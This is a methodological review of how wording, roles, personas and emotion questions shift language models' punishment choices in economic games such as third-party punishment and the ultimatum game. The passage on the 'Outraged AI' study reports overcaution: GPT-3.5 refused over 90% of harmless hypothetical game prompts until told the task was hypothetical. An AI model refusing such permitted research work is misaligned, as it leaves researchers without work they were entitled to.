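Each figure comes from about 25 runs, so the 36-point gap between "fine" and "charge" has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 57 points. The gap probably also overstates the true difference, because it is the largest of the ten gaps between pairs of the five words. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that commercial words turn a sanction into a price that the company can choose to pay. But "surcharge" is also a commercial word, and its result was close to that of "fine".

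The word mattered less when the payment and the chance of an audit strongly favored one choice. Gemini complied in 91% or 92% of runs with every word when the payment was large and an audit was likely, and in 20% or fewer when the payment was small and an audit was unlikely. A very unfair division or a very cheap punishment could hide a word's effect in the same way.

Other models, including xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, did not respond to the name of the penalty. But when the prompt mentioned no penalty, Grok complied in 100% of runs if the regulation "expects" certified suppliers and in 8% if it "recommends" them. "Recommends" is weaker than "expects", so this change altered the meaning as well as the tone. Still, a model that ignores one change of wording may react to another, so a tester can't conclude from one such test that the model is insensitive to wording in general.

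Small wording changes can also matter when they barely alter the meaning. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models decided how much to take from a shared resource or how much to contribute to a public good. Most prompts had a number already filled in and used one of four sentences to tell the model it could choose another. One sentence described the number as what "the system suggests", while another said it was "shown by default" and invited the model to select whatever it preferred.

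The researchers measured how much the pre-filled number gained from being there:

*pull* = probability of choosing the number when it is pre-filled − probability of choosing it when nothing is pre-filled.

If a model has a 10% chance of taking 23 tokens unprompted and a 70% chance when the prompt fills in 23, the pull is 0.6. The researchers read these probabilities directly from the models instead of estimating them from repeated answers, so the differences are not sampling noise. The same model could show a strong pull with one sentence and almost none with another. Wording that resembled an instruction increased the pull in the resource game but not in the contribution game. Because the same sentence had different effects in the two games, a result from a public goods game may not carry over to third-party punishment. Neither game had a punishment stage, and the researchers switched off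 the GPT models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed the results.

Lorè and Heydari (2023) had already found differences between models in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*. They combined four games with five stories, such as a summit between heads of state or a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times per model. The story influenced GPT-3.5's cooperation more than the payoffs did. The payoffs mattered more for GPT-4, although it always cooperated when the players were friends. In all these experiments the effect of wording depended on the model, which is one reason to expect that labels can affect choices without following the same order across Teo's four sizes.

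### Rejecting an offer or reducing a payoff

Eriksson and colleagues found that people reject an unfair offer more often than they pay to reduce the proposer's payoff. No published experiment appears to have repeated this comparison with language models. Researchers often give language models the ultimatum game, but the prompts use its standard wording. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) gives the responder the options "Accept" and "Reject". *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for the lowest acceptable offer and states that the responder will "reject" anything lower. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also asks for a minimum, once as an open question and once with a list of 21 amounts, and uses the phrase "Accept or Reject" both times.

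The missing experiment would take few resources to run, but the reduction factor would have to vary with the offer, equalling (100 − *m*) / *m* for an offer of *m* out of 100. A question about the lowest acceptable offer has no simple equivalent because it covers many offers, each with its own factor, so the researcher would have to present the offers one at a time.

No published experiment appears to have compared labels in the third-party game either, and the existing prompts for that game differ in their payoffs as well as their wording.

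## Giving the agent a role or a persona

A prompt usually sets who the agent is as well as what the punishment option is called. It can give the agent a position of authority ("You are the judge") or a character trait ("You are selfish"). The question can be about what *you* do or what *the participant* does. Each of these choices can change how often an agent punishes, for different reasons, even when the payoffs stay the same.

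### Position, character and grammatical person

Some of Eriksson and colleagues' participants declined to pay for a reduction because they felt it was not their role to punish. Calling the agent a judge removes that objection. The role may also suggest a duty to punish, since a judge who lets every offender go seems to be failing at the job, while an observer has no such duty. Judges in written text are often passing sentence, so the word "judge" could raise punishment by association alone. It could also lower punishment, because people expect judges to be impartial and to keep penalties in proportion.

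Giving the agent the role of victim is a bigger change because it usually alters the agent's payoffs too. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, victims also punished about twice as heavily as outsiders, even when punishing cost both the same.

Unlike a role, a persona indicates what the agent should value. A selfish observer has a reason to keep its points rather than spend them on punishment. An altruistic observer could punish or decline to, because giving up points to defend a stranger and refusing to hurt anyone are both altruistic. Some personas describe a trait more directly related to punishment, such as the justice-sensitivity profiles used by Liu and colleagues.

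Changing the grammatical person, from "Do you punish?" to "Does the participant punish?", changes the task from making a choice to predicting one. A Federal Reserve study makes a change of this kind. A model that would never punish could still correctly predict that a person would. Predictions can also distort the punishment rate. If a model estimates that 60% of people would punish a particular divider, and the prompt asks for the most likely choice, the right answer is "punish" every time and the measured rate is 100%.

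### Agents addressed as judges

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, gave agents both a role and a persona in the $30 third-party punishment game described earlier. The rules addressed each agent as "the judge". A profile gave its age, job and income, along with scores from 1 to 5 on nine traits, including altruism, agreeableness and "moral identity". The profile described moral identity as identification with values such as fairness, so the agents read the word "fairness" before the game, whatever their score.

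Each agent judged 60 divisions of money between two players. Player 1 gave Player 2 between $10 and $15 and kept the rest. The judge could accept and earn $10, or give up between $0 and $10 of that money to cut Player 1's earnings to zero. Zhou and colleagues ran the game with five models, all from 2024 or earlier, and with 54 people recruited online.

- *DeepSeek-V3* punished most. It punished unequal divisions at a high rate and largely ignored the price.
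- *GPT-4o and GPT-3.5* punished unfair divisions and left fair ones alone. Their average rates were close to the human average, but they punished the most unequal divisions more often than people did.
- *Llama 3 8B* also punished often, but it distinguished less between fair and unfair divisions and between low and high prices.
- *Qwen 2.5 7B* rarely punished and responded to neither the division nor the price.
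- *People* punished less as divisions became more equal and as the price rose.

People and agents saw the same instructions, so their punishment rates are comparable. But every agent was called a "judge", so the results cannot show whether the title raised or lowered punishment. To find out, a tester would have to run the same game with "observer" in place of "judge".

The instructions also stated that giving exactly $15 might indicate a fair distribution and that other allocations were "not absolutely fair". An agent that punishes a $17–$13 split may be applying this standard rather than any standard of its own. The reported punishment rates also include trials in which punishment cost nothing, so they are not purely rates of costly punishment.

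### The reasons the judges gave

Zhou and colleagues published sample explanations from agents with very different profiles. One was a well-paid doctor who scored 4.08 on moral identity and 4.03 on altruism, and another was a low-paid civil servant who scored 2.57 and 2.02, respectively. Both judged a division of $18 to $12, with punishment costing $5.

With DeepSeek-V3, both agents punished. The doctor agent cited its high moral identity and sense of social responsibility. The civil servant agent cited its low agreeableness and high neuroticism, which supposedly reduced its sympathy for Player 1 and strengthened its reaction, respectively. Two nearly opposite profiles led to the same choice, and each agent used its own scores to justify it. GPT-4o also punished under both profiles, but its explanations appealed to fairness and didn't mention the scores.

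The same profiles made a large difference when Zhou and colleagues asked the agents how willing they were to donate to charity, on a scale from 1 to 7. The doctor answered 7 on both models, while the civil servant answered 3 on DeepSeek-V3 and 2 on GPT-4o. At least in these examples, the persona changed what an agent said about helping without changing whether it punished.

Even when an agent cites its moral identity as the reason for a choice, something else may have caused it. A tester could check by changing only the agent's moral identity score and running the game again. The published analysis of trait effects covers the agents' stated willingness to help, not their punishment choices.

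Some of the explanations also fit the payoffs badly. The doctor's agent on DeepSeek-V3 gave correcting the imbalance between the players as its reason for punishing. But punishment took Player 1 from $18 to nothing and left Player 2 with $12, so the gap doubled from $6 to $12. More generally, if Player 2 receives *a* dollars, the gap is 30 − 2*a* before punishment and *a* afterwards. Since *a* was never below 10, no judge in this experiment could make the two players more equal. GPT-4o's explanations cited the hope of fairer divisions in later rounds, but each round had two new players. A wish to punish Player 1 for the unfairness would explain these choices better than either stated reason.

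GPT-3.5's sample answers, given under a profile with average scores, are less consistent. For a division of $20 to $10, it punished when punishment was free, accepted at a price of $2, punished at $5 and accepted at $10. With the price fixed at $5, it punished a divider who gave $10, accepted $12, punished $13 and accepted $15. These are single answers at a high randomness setting, so they are weak evidence of its punishment rates. But it gave a plausible explanation for each, calling $12 reasonable in one and $13 a bit low in another. One of its explanations for punishing mentioned being the judge, which is only a hint that the title mattered.

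### Personality prompts and rejected offers

Several studies have given personas to responders in the ultimatum game. Their results concern rejection, not third-party punishment.

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, varied two personality traits, agreeableness and openness (roughly, interest in new ideas and experiences), over nine levels each. The prompts described the responder with adjectives for the trait, qualified by words from "a bit" to "extremely". Seven models accepted or rejected offers of a share of $10, with 50 runs for every combination of trait level and offer.

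Zakazov and colleagues compared their results with a doctoral dissertation by Mehta, who had found that more agreeable people and more open people were both more likely to accept unfair offers. More agreeable agents also accepted more, but in all seven models more open agents rejected more, the opposite of the human result. In every model except GPT-4, acceptance moved against the overall trend at some step on the nine-level scale, so a tester cannot assume that stronger wording will have a stronger effect.

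The same models completed a 300-item personality questionnaire, a conventional check of personas, and their scores followed the traits the researchers had assigned. A questionnaire can therefore confirm that a model describes itself as the persona would, but not that it will accept or punish as such a person would.

The openness result is a failure to simulate people, but not clearly a failure to follow instructions, because describing someone as open to new ideas does not specify how they should respond to an offer of $2. A single dissertation is also a weak benchmark, and a correlation among ordinary people may not hold for someone who is "extremely" open.

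Zakazov and colleagues also tested a change of grammatical person, but only on GPT-4o-mini. Four prompts asked the model to imagine being someone with the given traits, and a fifth asked it to consider "a person" with those traits. Openness had the same reversed effect in all five. The results for agreeableness were similar in the first four, but with the third-person prompt the model accepted only offers above $2. Ordinary rewording is a less likely explanation for this difference, because the first four prompts paraphrase one another and gave similar results. However, the test used only one third-person sentence on one small model, and the comparison doesn't show whether the model was predicting another person's choice or reacting to the new sentence.

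The researchers' other experiment shows how a character's personality can conflict with its position. In this version of Milgram's obedience study, the model continued a story in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. On GPT-4o, the teacher stopped at level 33.9 on average when described as extremely disagreeable, at 29.4 with no personality description, and at 5.5 when extremely agreeable. People show the opposite pattern, with more agreeable participants giving stronger shocks. The experiment measured obedience, not a free choice to pay for punishment, but it suggests that an agreeable judge might refuse to punish because of the harm, even though the position seems to call for punishment.

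### Personas that describe how a person punishes

More detailed personas have brought models closer to human rejection rates. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, took their personas from a survey of 1,000 Americans. Each agent received one respondent's age, gender and country, and their scores on a reasoning test and 21 measures of economic behaviour. The agents then responded to offers of a share of 100 coins, each worth 10 cents.

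Without personas, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. With personas, they rejected unfair offers more often, and acceptance rose gradually with the offer, as it does in people. Kitadai and colleagues calculated the distance between the models' responses and human data, where zero would be a perfect match. Personas using all 21 measures reduced this distance from 0.289 to 0.090 for GPT-4o, from 0.332 to 0.141 for Claude and from 0.227 to 0.172 for Gemini. A shorter list of six measures worked better for Gemini, reducing the distance to 0.082.

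The 21 measures include two kinds of punishment, as well as dislike of having less than others. The prompt therefore gave each agent information about how the person it represented punishes and feels about inequality, and the researchers then measured whether the agent rejected unequal offers. The result is therefore good evidence that models can apply a described preference in a new game, but much weaker evidence about whether they have a fairness principle of their own.

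The agents as a group could also match the human rejection rate even if the wrong individual agents rejected offers. The survey respondents were not the people who played in the human ultimatum experiment, so nobody could check whether each agent rejected the same offers as the person it was built from would have.

### Selfish agents that cooperate more

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found personas that had the opposite of their expected effect. The experiment measured only cooperation, and players could not pay to punish each other. In each game, two copies of a model each received a line such as "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", then played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers ran 10,000 games in five languages and multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

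The table shows the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one, in percentage points. A negative number means agents cooperated more with the selfish persona.

| Model | No payoff above 1 | Larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
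| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at every payoff scale. Claude, Gemini and GPT did so only when the payoffs were small. With larger payoffs, the persona made Claude and Gemini cooperate less, as expected, and had almost no effect on GPT. A persona that works as intended when payoffs are in dollars may therefore fail in the same game when they are fractions of a dollar.

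Han and colleagues do not claim to know why the effect reverses. One possible explanation is that some models misread the payoffs. The game states them as penalties, which players should keep low:

- If both choose Option A, each receives a penalty of 6.
- If both choose Option B, each receives a penalty of 2.
- If they choose differently, the player who chose A receives 0 and the player who chose B receives 10.

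Option A always gives the player who chooses it a lower penalty, so A is the selfish choice and B is the cooperative one. If a model mistakes these penalties for rewards, A becomes the cooperative choice and B the selfish one. B then always earns the player more, but two players earn 6 each if both choose A and only 2 each if both choose B. Such a model could follow its persona perfectly and still produce a reversed result.

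The Arabic and Chinese prompts made this mistake easy to make, because they listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. But those two languages account for only two-fifths of the games, so on their own they could move the overall difference by at most 40 points, and Qwen's differences were 68 and 91. Qwen must have shown the reversal in other languages too, perhaps because it misread those prompts as well. The two faulty prompts might be enough to explain Grok's 30-point difference at larger payoffs.

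The same ambiguity could arise in a punishment test. If an agent gives up points to punish others more often when the prompt calls it selfish, it may have ignored the persona or misunderstood who loses the points. Asking it in a separate run to calculate everyone's earnings under each option would help distinguish these explanations.

### Role descriptions against visible payoffs

A role can also give an agent goals that the payoffs don't include. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) cast four agents as an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose between a greener and a less green action, such as clean or polluting production. The researchers varied whether the agents received role descriptions and whether they saw a table of payoffs. This experiment also had no punishment option. It measured whether the agents reached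 a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent could gain by changing only its own choice.

In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured an equilibrium of pollution and other less green actions. Agents with role descriptions almost never reached it, even when they could see the payoffs. Without role descriptions but with visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90% of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B never reached it under any condition.

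Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress choices based on payoffs, but only their prompt without role descriptions told the agent to choose "based on the payoff information provided". That instruction could account for some or all of the difference, and an agent with a role might have followed it too.

The outcome measure also makes the effect look larger than it would for a single agent, because all four agents must choose the payoff-maximising action for a run to count as equilibrium. If each did so independently half the time, the group would reach equilibrium in only 6% of runs (0.5⁴). Some agents may therefore have followed their payoffs even where the rate is near zero. In one published example, an industrialist with a role description and visible payoffs chose to pollute and cited the higher payoff.

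The researchers also tried seven versions of the role prompts, including a bare role label, a crude stereotype, and a version that told agents to maximise their payoffs and use the persona only for style. Across the seven versions, each scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 types of outcome, and as many as five in some cases. The researchers attribute this variation to the wording because it was similar across the four models. That does not rule out chance, since similar amounts of random variation in each model could also produce this similarity. Repeating one version seven times would show how many types of outcome arise when the wording stays the same.

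A punishment test that compares a "judge" with an "observer" should change only the title in the prompt. If the judge's prompt also mentions upholding fairness and the observer's mentions earning points, those instructions could explain any difference in punishment.

### When sensitivity to a persona is a fault

Whether a persona should change punishment depends on what the prompt asks for. An agent told to play a selfish observer is following instructions if it stops paying to punish. If it pays as often as an agent told to play an altruistic one, it has probably ignored its instructions, and it would be odd to praise it for a stable fairness principle. Kitadai and colleagues gave their agents personas that described how people punish, and the agents did roughly what they should have done.

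Other details have no obvious bearing on the choice. If an agent punishes more when the prompt makes it a courier instead of a doctor, with the payoffs and its traits unchanged, a likely explanation is an association the model has learned. This effect is a fault in a test of whether the model applies one standard of fairness, but a researcher simulating a population may want it, provided that couriers and doctors really differ in this way. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents ages, jobs and incomes to reproduce such variety.

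The judge's title falls between these cases because it contains no instruction to punish, but a sensible reader could infer one. A tester can make that inference less likely by adding the same sentence to the judge and observer prompts: "You are free to punish or not, and neither choice is a failure to do your job." If this removes a difference between the judge's and observer's choices, the difference probably came from the assumed duty; otherwise, the title itself is a more likely cause.

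It also matters whether a persona increases punishment of selfish dividers only or of all dividers. For example, an agent with no persona might punish 50% of selfish dividers and 5% of those who split equally, and a persona described as caring deeply about justice might raise the first figure to 80%. If the second figure stays near 5%, the agent has become more responsive to unfairness, as the persona implies. If it rises to 35%, the gap is still 45 points, so the agent has become harsher overall but no better at telling fair from unfair.

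Researchers can run a similar check on a selfish persona by varying how much the agent pays to punish. A selfish agent has a reason to avoid punishment that costs it money, but not punishment that is free. If the persona reduces punishment just as much when punishing is free, the agent may be responding to the word "selfish" for some reason other than saving money.

The GPT-4o agents without a persona punished every time, so leaving out the persona does not guarantee a more natural result. A test without a persona measures the model's default behaviour under that prompt, while Zhou and colleagues' results describe models cast as judges with detailed profiles. The punishment rate from one kind of test should therefore not be used to estimate the rate in the other.

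## Deciding what to ask before the choice

A prompt can ask the agent other questions before it chooses, and the agent's answers then become part of the input for its choice. In *Outraged AI*, posted in October 2025, Liu and colleagues asked 4,068 agents and 1,017 people how they felt about each division of money. In a follow-up without this question, both agents and people punished less.

The game was nearly the same as the one Zhou and colleagues gave their "judges", who could "accept" a division or pay to "punish" the divider. Each participant made 60 choices, one for each of six divisions of 30 points (from 15–15 to 20–10) at each of ten prices for punishing (from 0 to 9 of the observer's 10 points). The agents ran on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with 1,017 agents on each.

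After seeing a division, and again after choosing, participants rated how pleasant and how strong their feelings were, each on a scale from −100 to 100. People made their first ratings before they learned the price, but the models received the division, the price and all the questions in one message, so their ratings of the division could already reflect the price. Three of the four models gave more negative ratings when the price was higher.

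The models answered in a single line, giving the first ratings, then the choice, then the second ratings. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reason before they write an answer, so they could settle on a choice first and produce ratings to match. A tester who needs the first ratings to come before the choice should ask for them in a separate message.

### Punishing almost every unequal split

People punished 40% of the unequal divisions, compared with 82% for o3-mini, 92% for GPT-3.5, 93% for DeepSeek-R1 and 98% for DeepSeek-V3. The table gives punishment rates for three of the divisions, calculated from Liu and colleagues' published regression coefficients. The first figure in each cell is the rate when punishment was free, and the second is when it cost 9 of the observer's 10 points.

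| | 15–15 split | 16–14 split | 20–10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% / 7% | 39% / 9% | 84% / 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% / 57% | 70% / 89% | 99% / 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% / 0% | 99% / 92% | 100% / 100% |
| o3-mini | 1% / 1% | 99% / 35% | 100% / 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% / 8% | 98% / 85% | 99% / 90% |

When punishment was free, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini almost never punished an equal split but almost always punished one that was a single point away from equal. People's punishment rate rose gradually as the split became less equal.

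The instructions may have contributed to this jump because they included the sentence from Zhou and colleagues' game that calls unequal splits "not absolutely fair". People received equivalent instructions and still left most 16–14 splits unpunished, but models may take such a hint more literally. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that the best way to make a model apply a particular standard of fairness is to state it as a mathematical objective without using the word "fairness", because the word brings in the model's own notions. A tester who wants to know how unequal a split must be before an agent punishes it should leave the hint out.

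Liu and colleagues also conclude that the models responded less to cost than people did. This is clearest for DeepSeek-V3, which barely responded to cost. The conclusion fits o3-mini less well. At the 16–14 split, its punishment rate fell by 64 percentage points as the cost rose from 0 to 9, compared with 30 points for people, who started from a lower rate.

GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was expensive, and it punished more than half of the equal splits. It had refused over 90% of the prompts until the researchers added a message, used only for this model, saying that the task was hypothetical and had no real consequences. The message might explain why a high price didn't deter GPT-3.5 from punishing, but not why it punished more when the price was higher.

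The stakes also differed. The models' prompts gave the amounts in dollars, while the human participants played for points worth 0.01 yuan each, so they never gave up more than 0.09 yuan in a round. They still responded strongly to the price.

### What the question about feelings changed

To find out whether the ratings affected the choices, Liu and colleagues had the agents play all 60 rounds again without them. The new prompt asked only for the choice. The researchers estimated the effect of the feelings question with a regression on the log-odds of punishing. Its coefficients are easier to read as probabilities. A participant with a 50% chance of punishing without the question would have the following chance with it:

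- people: 66%
- o3-mini: 67%
- DeepSeek-R1: 85%
- DeepSeek-V3: 92%
- GPT-3.5: 99%

The question therefore increased punishment in all four models, and by more than in people in every model except o3-mini.

The comparison with people is weak, however. Only 76 people took part, and they played 20 short rounds instead of 60. They also saw much harsher divisions, in which the divider kept between 77% and 90% of the money, compared with at most 67% for the models. Because these ranges do not overlap, the regression relies on the same trend holding across both. The increase within each model does not depend on this assumption.

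People punished more in the ten rounds with ratings than in the five before (*p* = .013), and they still punished more in the five rounds afterwards (*p* = .048). A rating in an early round might also affect an agent's later choices if the agent can still see the earlier conversation.

The two prompts for the models also differed in the sample answers they included to show the format. The sample in the version with ratings gave a negative feeling, then the choice to punish, then a positive feeling. The researchers reported the same sequence in their results. Unfairness produced negative feelings, negative feelings went with punishment, and most models reported feeling better after punishing. The sample in the other prompt also showed a choice to punish, but no feelings. The models did not simply copy the sample, since three of the four reported positive feelings about equal splits, but it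 could still have strengthened the link between feeling bad and punishing. A safer prompt would describe the format without filling in any values, or would vary the values at random.

### Does the experiment rule out patterns from training text?

Liu and colleagues argue that their manipulation shows the models did not merely inherit the link between emotion and punishment from their training data. They suggest that the models' decisions may instead come from an intermediate emotional state.

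The researchers changed the prompt and the choices changed, so the experiment shows that the question increased punishment, but it cannot show why. An emotional state could produce this result, and so could a learned association. Stories and news reports often describe people who become outraged and then retaliate, so a model trained on such text could learn that talk of negative feelings tends to precede punishment. It would then punish more often when a prompt made it write down a negative feeling first.

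Using numbers instead of emotion words was meant to make the models rely less on memorised phrases, and it may have helped. But the prompt still explained that lower scores meant more negative emotions and asked the models to answer according to their true feelings. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* provides separate evidence that emotional text can act as a cue. Saim and Jiang added emotion to descriptions of moral situations and found that models judged the behaviour less acceptable when the emotion was negative and more acceptable when it was positive. Up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments reversed.

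The effect was also larger in GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which write the rating before the choice, than in the two reasoning models, which can decide before writing the rating. This is consistent with the written rating acting as a cue, but four models are too few to establish this. The paper's earlier title, *Prompted to Feel, Primed to Punish*, is closer to what the experiment supports.

To test whether any extra question before the choice would have had the same effect, the researchers had 66 other people solve simple sums and click the answers on the same grid. The sums did not detectably change how often these people punished, and these people punished less than those who rated their feelings (*p* = .0004). That *p*-value is probably too low, because the test treated each person's ten choices as independent.

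Liu and colleagues seem to have run this control only on people. A figure caption describes an arithmetic version of the models' prompt, but the published prompts do not include one and the published results give no figures for it. Nobody has therefore separated the effect on models of being asked about feelings from the effect of having to write some numbers first. Running the arithmetic version on models would separate these effects, but it would not distinguish an emotional state from a learned association.

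As the price of punishment rose, the link between reported feelings and punishment weakened in people but strengthened in the reasoning models. The researchers offer this as further evidence that models and people differ, but the result for o3-mini, at least, has a simpler explanation. When punishment was free, o3-mini punished about 99% of unequal splits whatever it reported feeling. Its choices varied enough for a link to appear only at higher prices.

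The simplest solution for a test of fairness is to leave out questions about feelings. If the tester needs ratings of feelings, they can ask for them after the choice, or before it in a random half of the runs and report the punishment rate for each half separately.

### Profiles that describe sensitivity to injustice

Liu and colleagues also gave each agent the persona of one of the 1,017 people. The profile included the person's age, gender and home city, along with scores for autistic traits, emotional reactivity, depressive symptoms, concern for others' payoffs and justice sensitivity. The justice sensitivity score came from a ten-item questionnaire about how strongly people react when they see someone else treated unfairly. The profile listed this score beside the average and explained that higher scores mean greater sensitivity to injustice. One agent, for example, was a 26-year-old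 man from Wuxi with a score of 12, when the average was about 32. The prompt then told the agent to forget that it was an AI model and be this person.

The profiles therefore described a tendency very close to the one the game was measuring. To see how much the profiles mattered, the researchers ran the same game without them. The table shows the average punishment rate over all 60 rounds, including those with equal splits. The spread is the standard deviation across agents, in percentage points.

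| | Rate with profiles | Rate without | Spread with profiles | Spread without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 85% | 5 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 68% | 75% | 18 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 83% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 83% | 11 | 2 |

People punished in 35% of rounds, with a spread of 21 points. The profiles brought o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 a little closer to that rate, but all four models still punished at least about twice as often as people. Without profiles, both DeepSeek models averaged 83%, the same rate as an agent that punished every unequal split and no equal one (50 of the 60 rounds).

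The profiles had a much larger effect on how much agents differed from one another. Without them, agents on the same model behaved almost identically. Liu and colleagues also compared how feelings and choices varied together across agents and across people. The patterns for o3-mini and people correlated at 0.75 with profiles and at about zero without them. This measure depends on differences between individuals, so the resemblance to people came largely from the profiles.

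The profiles also affected the paper's main conclusion, that models give emotion more weight than cost. The researchers trained a program to predict each choice from the division, the price and the first pair of ratings, then calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions. For o3-mini with profiles, which included a score for emotional reactivity, the ratings contributed 65% and the price 27%. Without profiles, the ratings contributed 41% and the price 44%. For DeepSeek-R1, the ratings contributed more than the price with or without profiles.

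The researchers added or removed the whole profile at once, so these results don't show what the justice-sensitivity score did by itself. Across all the traits they examined, differences in scores went with larger differences in punishment among the agents than among people. An agent told that it is unusually sensitive to injustice may therefore exaggerate that trait.

### Removing points without calling it punishment

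In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University, the agents had no profiles and answered no questions about feelings. In the third-party game, Participant B took from Participant C, gaining 30 points while C lost 50. The agent could then pay 6 points to "Remove 30 points" from B, or "Do nothing".

Li and Shirado tested two versions of a model from each of five families, one with reasoning and one without, with 100 runs per game. They also ran two games in which the agent was the victim. In the second-party game, the agent had given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return, and it could remove 30 of the partner's points at the same price. In the ultimatum game, the agent stated the lowest offer, out of 100, that it would accept, so a higher number means it was more willing to punish. Each cell lists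 the result without reasoning, then the result with reasoning.

| Models | Third-party: removed points | Second-party: removed points | Ultimatum: lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 98% / 59% | 13% / 4% | 10.0 / 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 81% | 100% / 74% | 9.2 / 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 95% / 100% | 90% / 79% | 10.0 / 21.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 97% / 100% | 92% / 74% | 20.1 / 22.1 |
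| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off / on | 100% / 59% | 96% / 57% | 27.5 / 21.2 |

Models with reasoning punished less than those without it in all five families in the second-party game, but in only three in the other two games. These results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that reasoning models consistently reduce norm enforcement. In the third-party game, the models without reasoning already removed points in at least 95% of runs, so reasoning could have raised the rate only slightly.

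These high rates show that models will pay to reduce someone's earnings without seeing the word "punish", rating their feelings or reading a profile. But B took from C in every run, so we can't tell whether the models were enforcing fairness.

The offence seems to matter a great deal. GPT-4o removed points from 98% of those who took from a stranger, but from only 13% of partners who had failed to repay its generosity. The option and its price were the same in both games. None of the ten models punished more often as a victim than as an outsider, whereas Fehr and Fischbacher found that victims punished more heavily. The agents may have reacted more strongly to taking than to a failure to give. These results give no sign that the heading "Penalty phase" in the second-party prompt raised punishment, but the games differ too much to test this.

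### Separating the label from everything else

The two studies describe reasoning models differently. Liu and colleagues describe them as more sensitive to cost and closer to people, but still strict about unfairness. Li and Shirado describe them as calculating players that often decline to pay. It would be a mistake to credit this difference to the label, which is "punish" in one prompt and "remove" points in the other. Two DeepSeek models appear in both studies. DeepSeek-R1 punished less often than DeepSeek-V3 in the first study (93% of unequal splits against 98%) and more often in the second (100% against 95%), but many things could have produced that small reversal.

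| | *Outraged AI* | *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* |
|---|---|---|
| Options | "punish" or "accept" | "Remove 30 points" or "Do nothing" |
| Offence | kept up to two-thirds of a shared sum | took points from another player |
| Price | 0 to 9 of the agent's 10 points | 6 of its 100 points |
| Effect on the offender | loses everything | loses exactly what was gained |
| Future rounds | always with new players | uncertain |
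| Profiles | yes, in the main study | no |
| Question about feelings | yes, in the main study | no |

The two studies also have only one reasoning model in common, DeepSeek-R1, and they may have used different versions of it. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

To test the effect of the label, a tester would take one of these prompts and change only "punish" to "remove points". In the prompt used by Liu and colleagues, "punish" or "punishment" appears in the rules, the line that gives the price and the key to the answers, so the tester would have to replace it in all three. Both versions should state exactly how much the divider loses and call the alternative "do nothing". Both should leave out the profiles, the sentence about fair splits and the question about feelings. The effect of the label is the punishment rate under "punish" minus the rate under "remove points", for the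 same model, division and price.

The tester should also choose a price that leaves room for the punishment rate to rise or fall. For o3-mini, a 16–14 split at a price of 9 would be a good starting point, since the model punished in 35% of those rounds.

Asking about feelings in half of the runs under each label would show whether the question and the label reinforce each other. Suppose an agent that isn't asked the question punishes in 50% of runs under "punish" and 40% under "remove points", and that asking it raises these rates to 85% and 50%. The label effect would then be 10 percentage points without the question and 35 with it. A tester who always asked the question would attribute all 35 points to the label, although 25 of them appear only when the question is asked.

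## Choosing conditions that separate a fairness principle from learned associations

Changing only "punish" to "remove points" can show that a label has an effect, but not why. At least four explanations could account for a model's punishment:

- *Outcome preference*: the agent cares what everyone ends up with, and punishes if it prefers the earnings that result.
- *Moral judgment*: the agent weighs how right or wrong the act is, and the words are legitimately part of what it judges.
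- *Learned association*: training has linked certain words, or this type of game, with punishing.
- *Guess about the prompter*: the agent chooses what it takes the prompt's writer to want.

Only a preference about outcomes, such as a preference for equal earnings, rules out a label effect altogether. Fairness principles can also concern the divider's conduct. For example, the rule "people should share a windfall equally" doesn't mention the label either.

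### What an outcome preference predicts

The best-known outcome preference is the inequality aversion that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. As Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, set it out, the utility of player *i* among *n* players with earnings *x* is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0).

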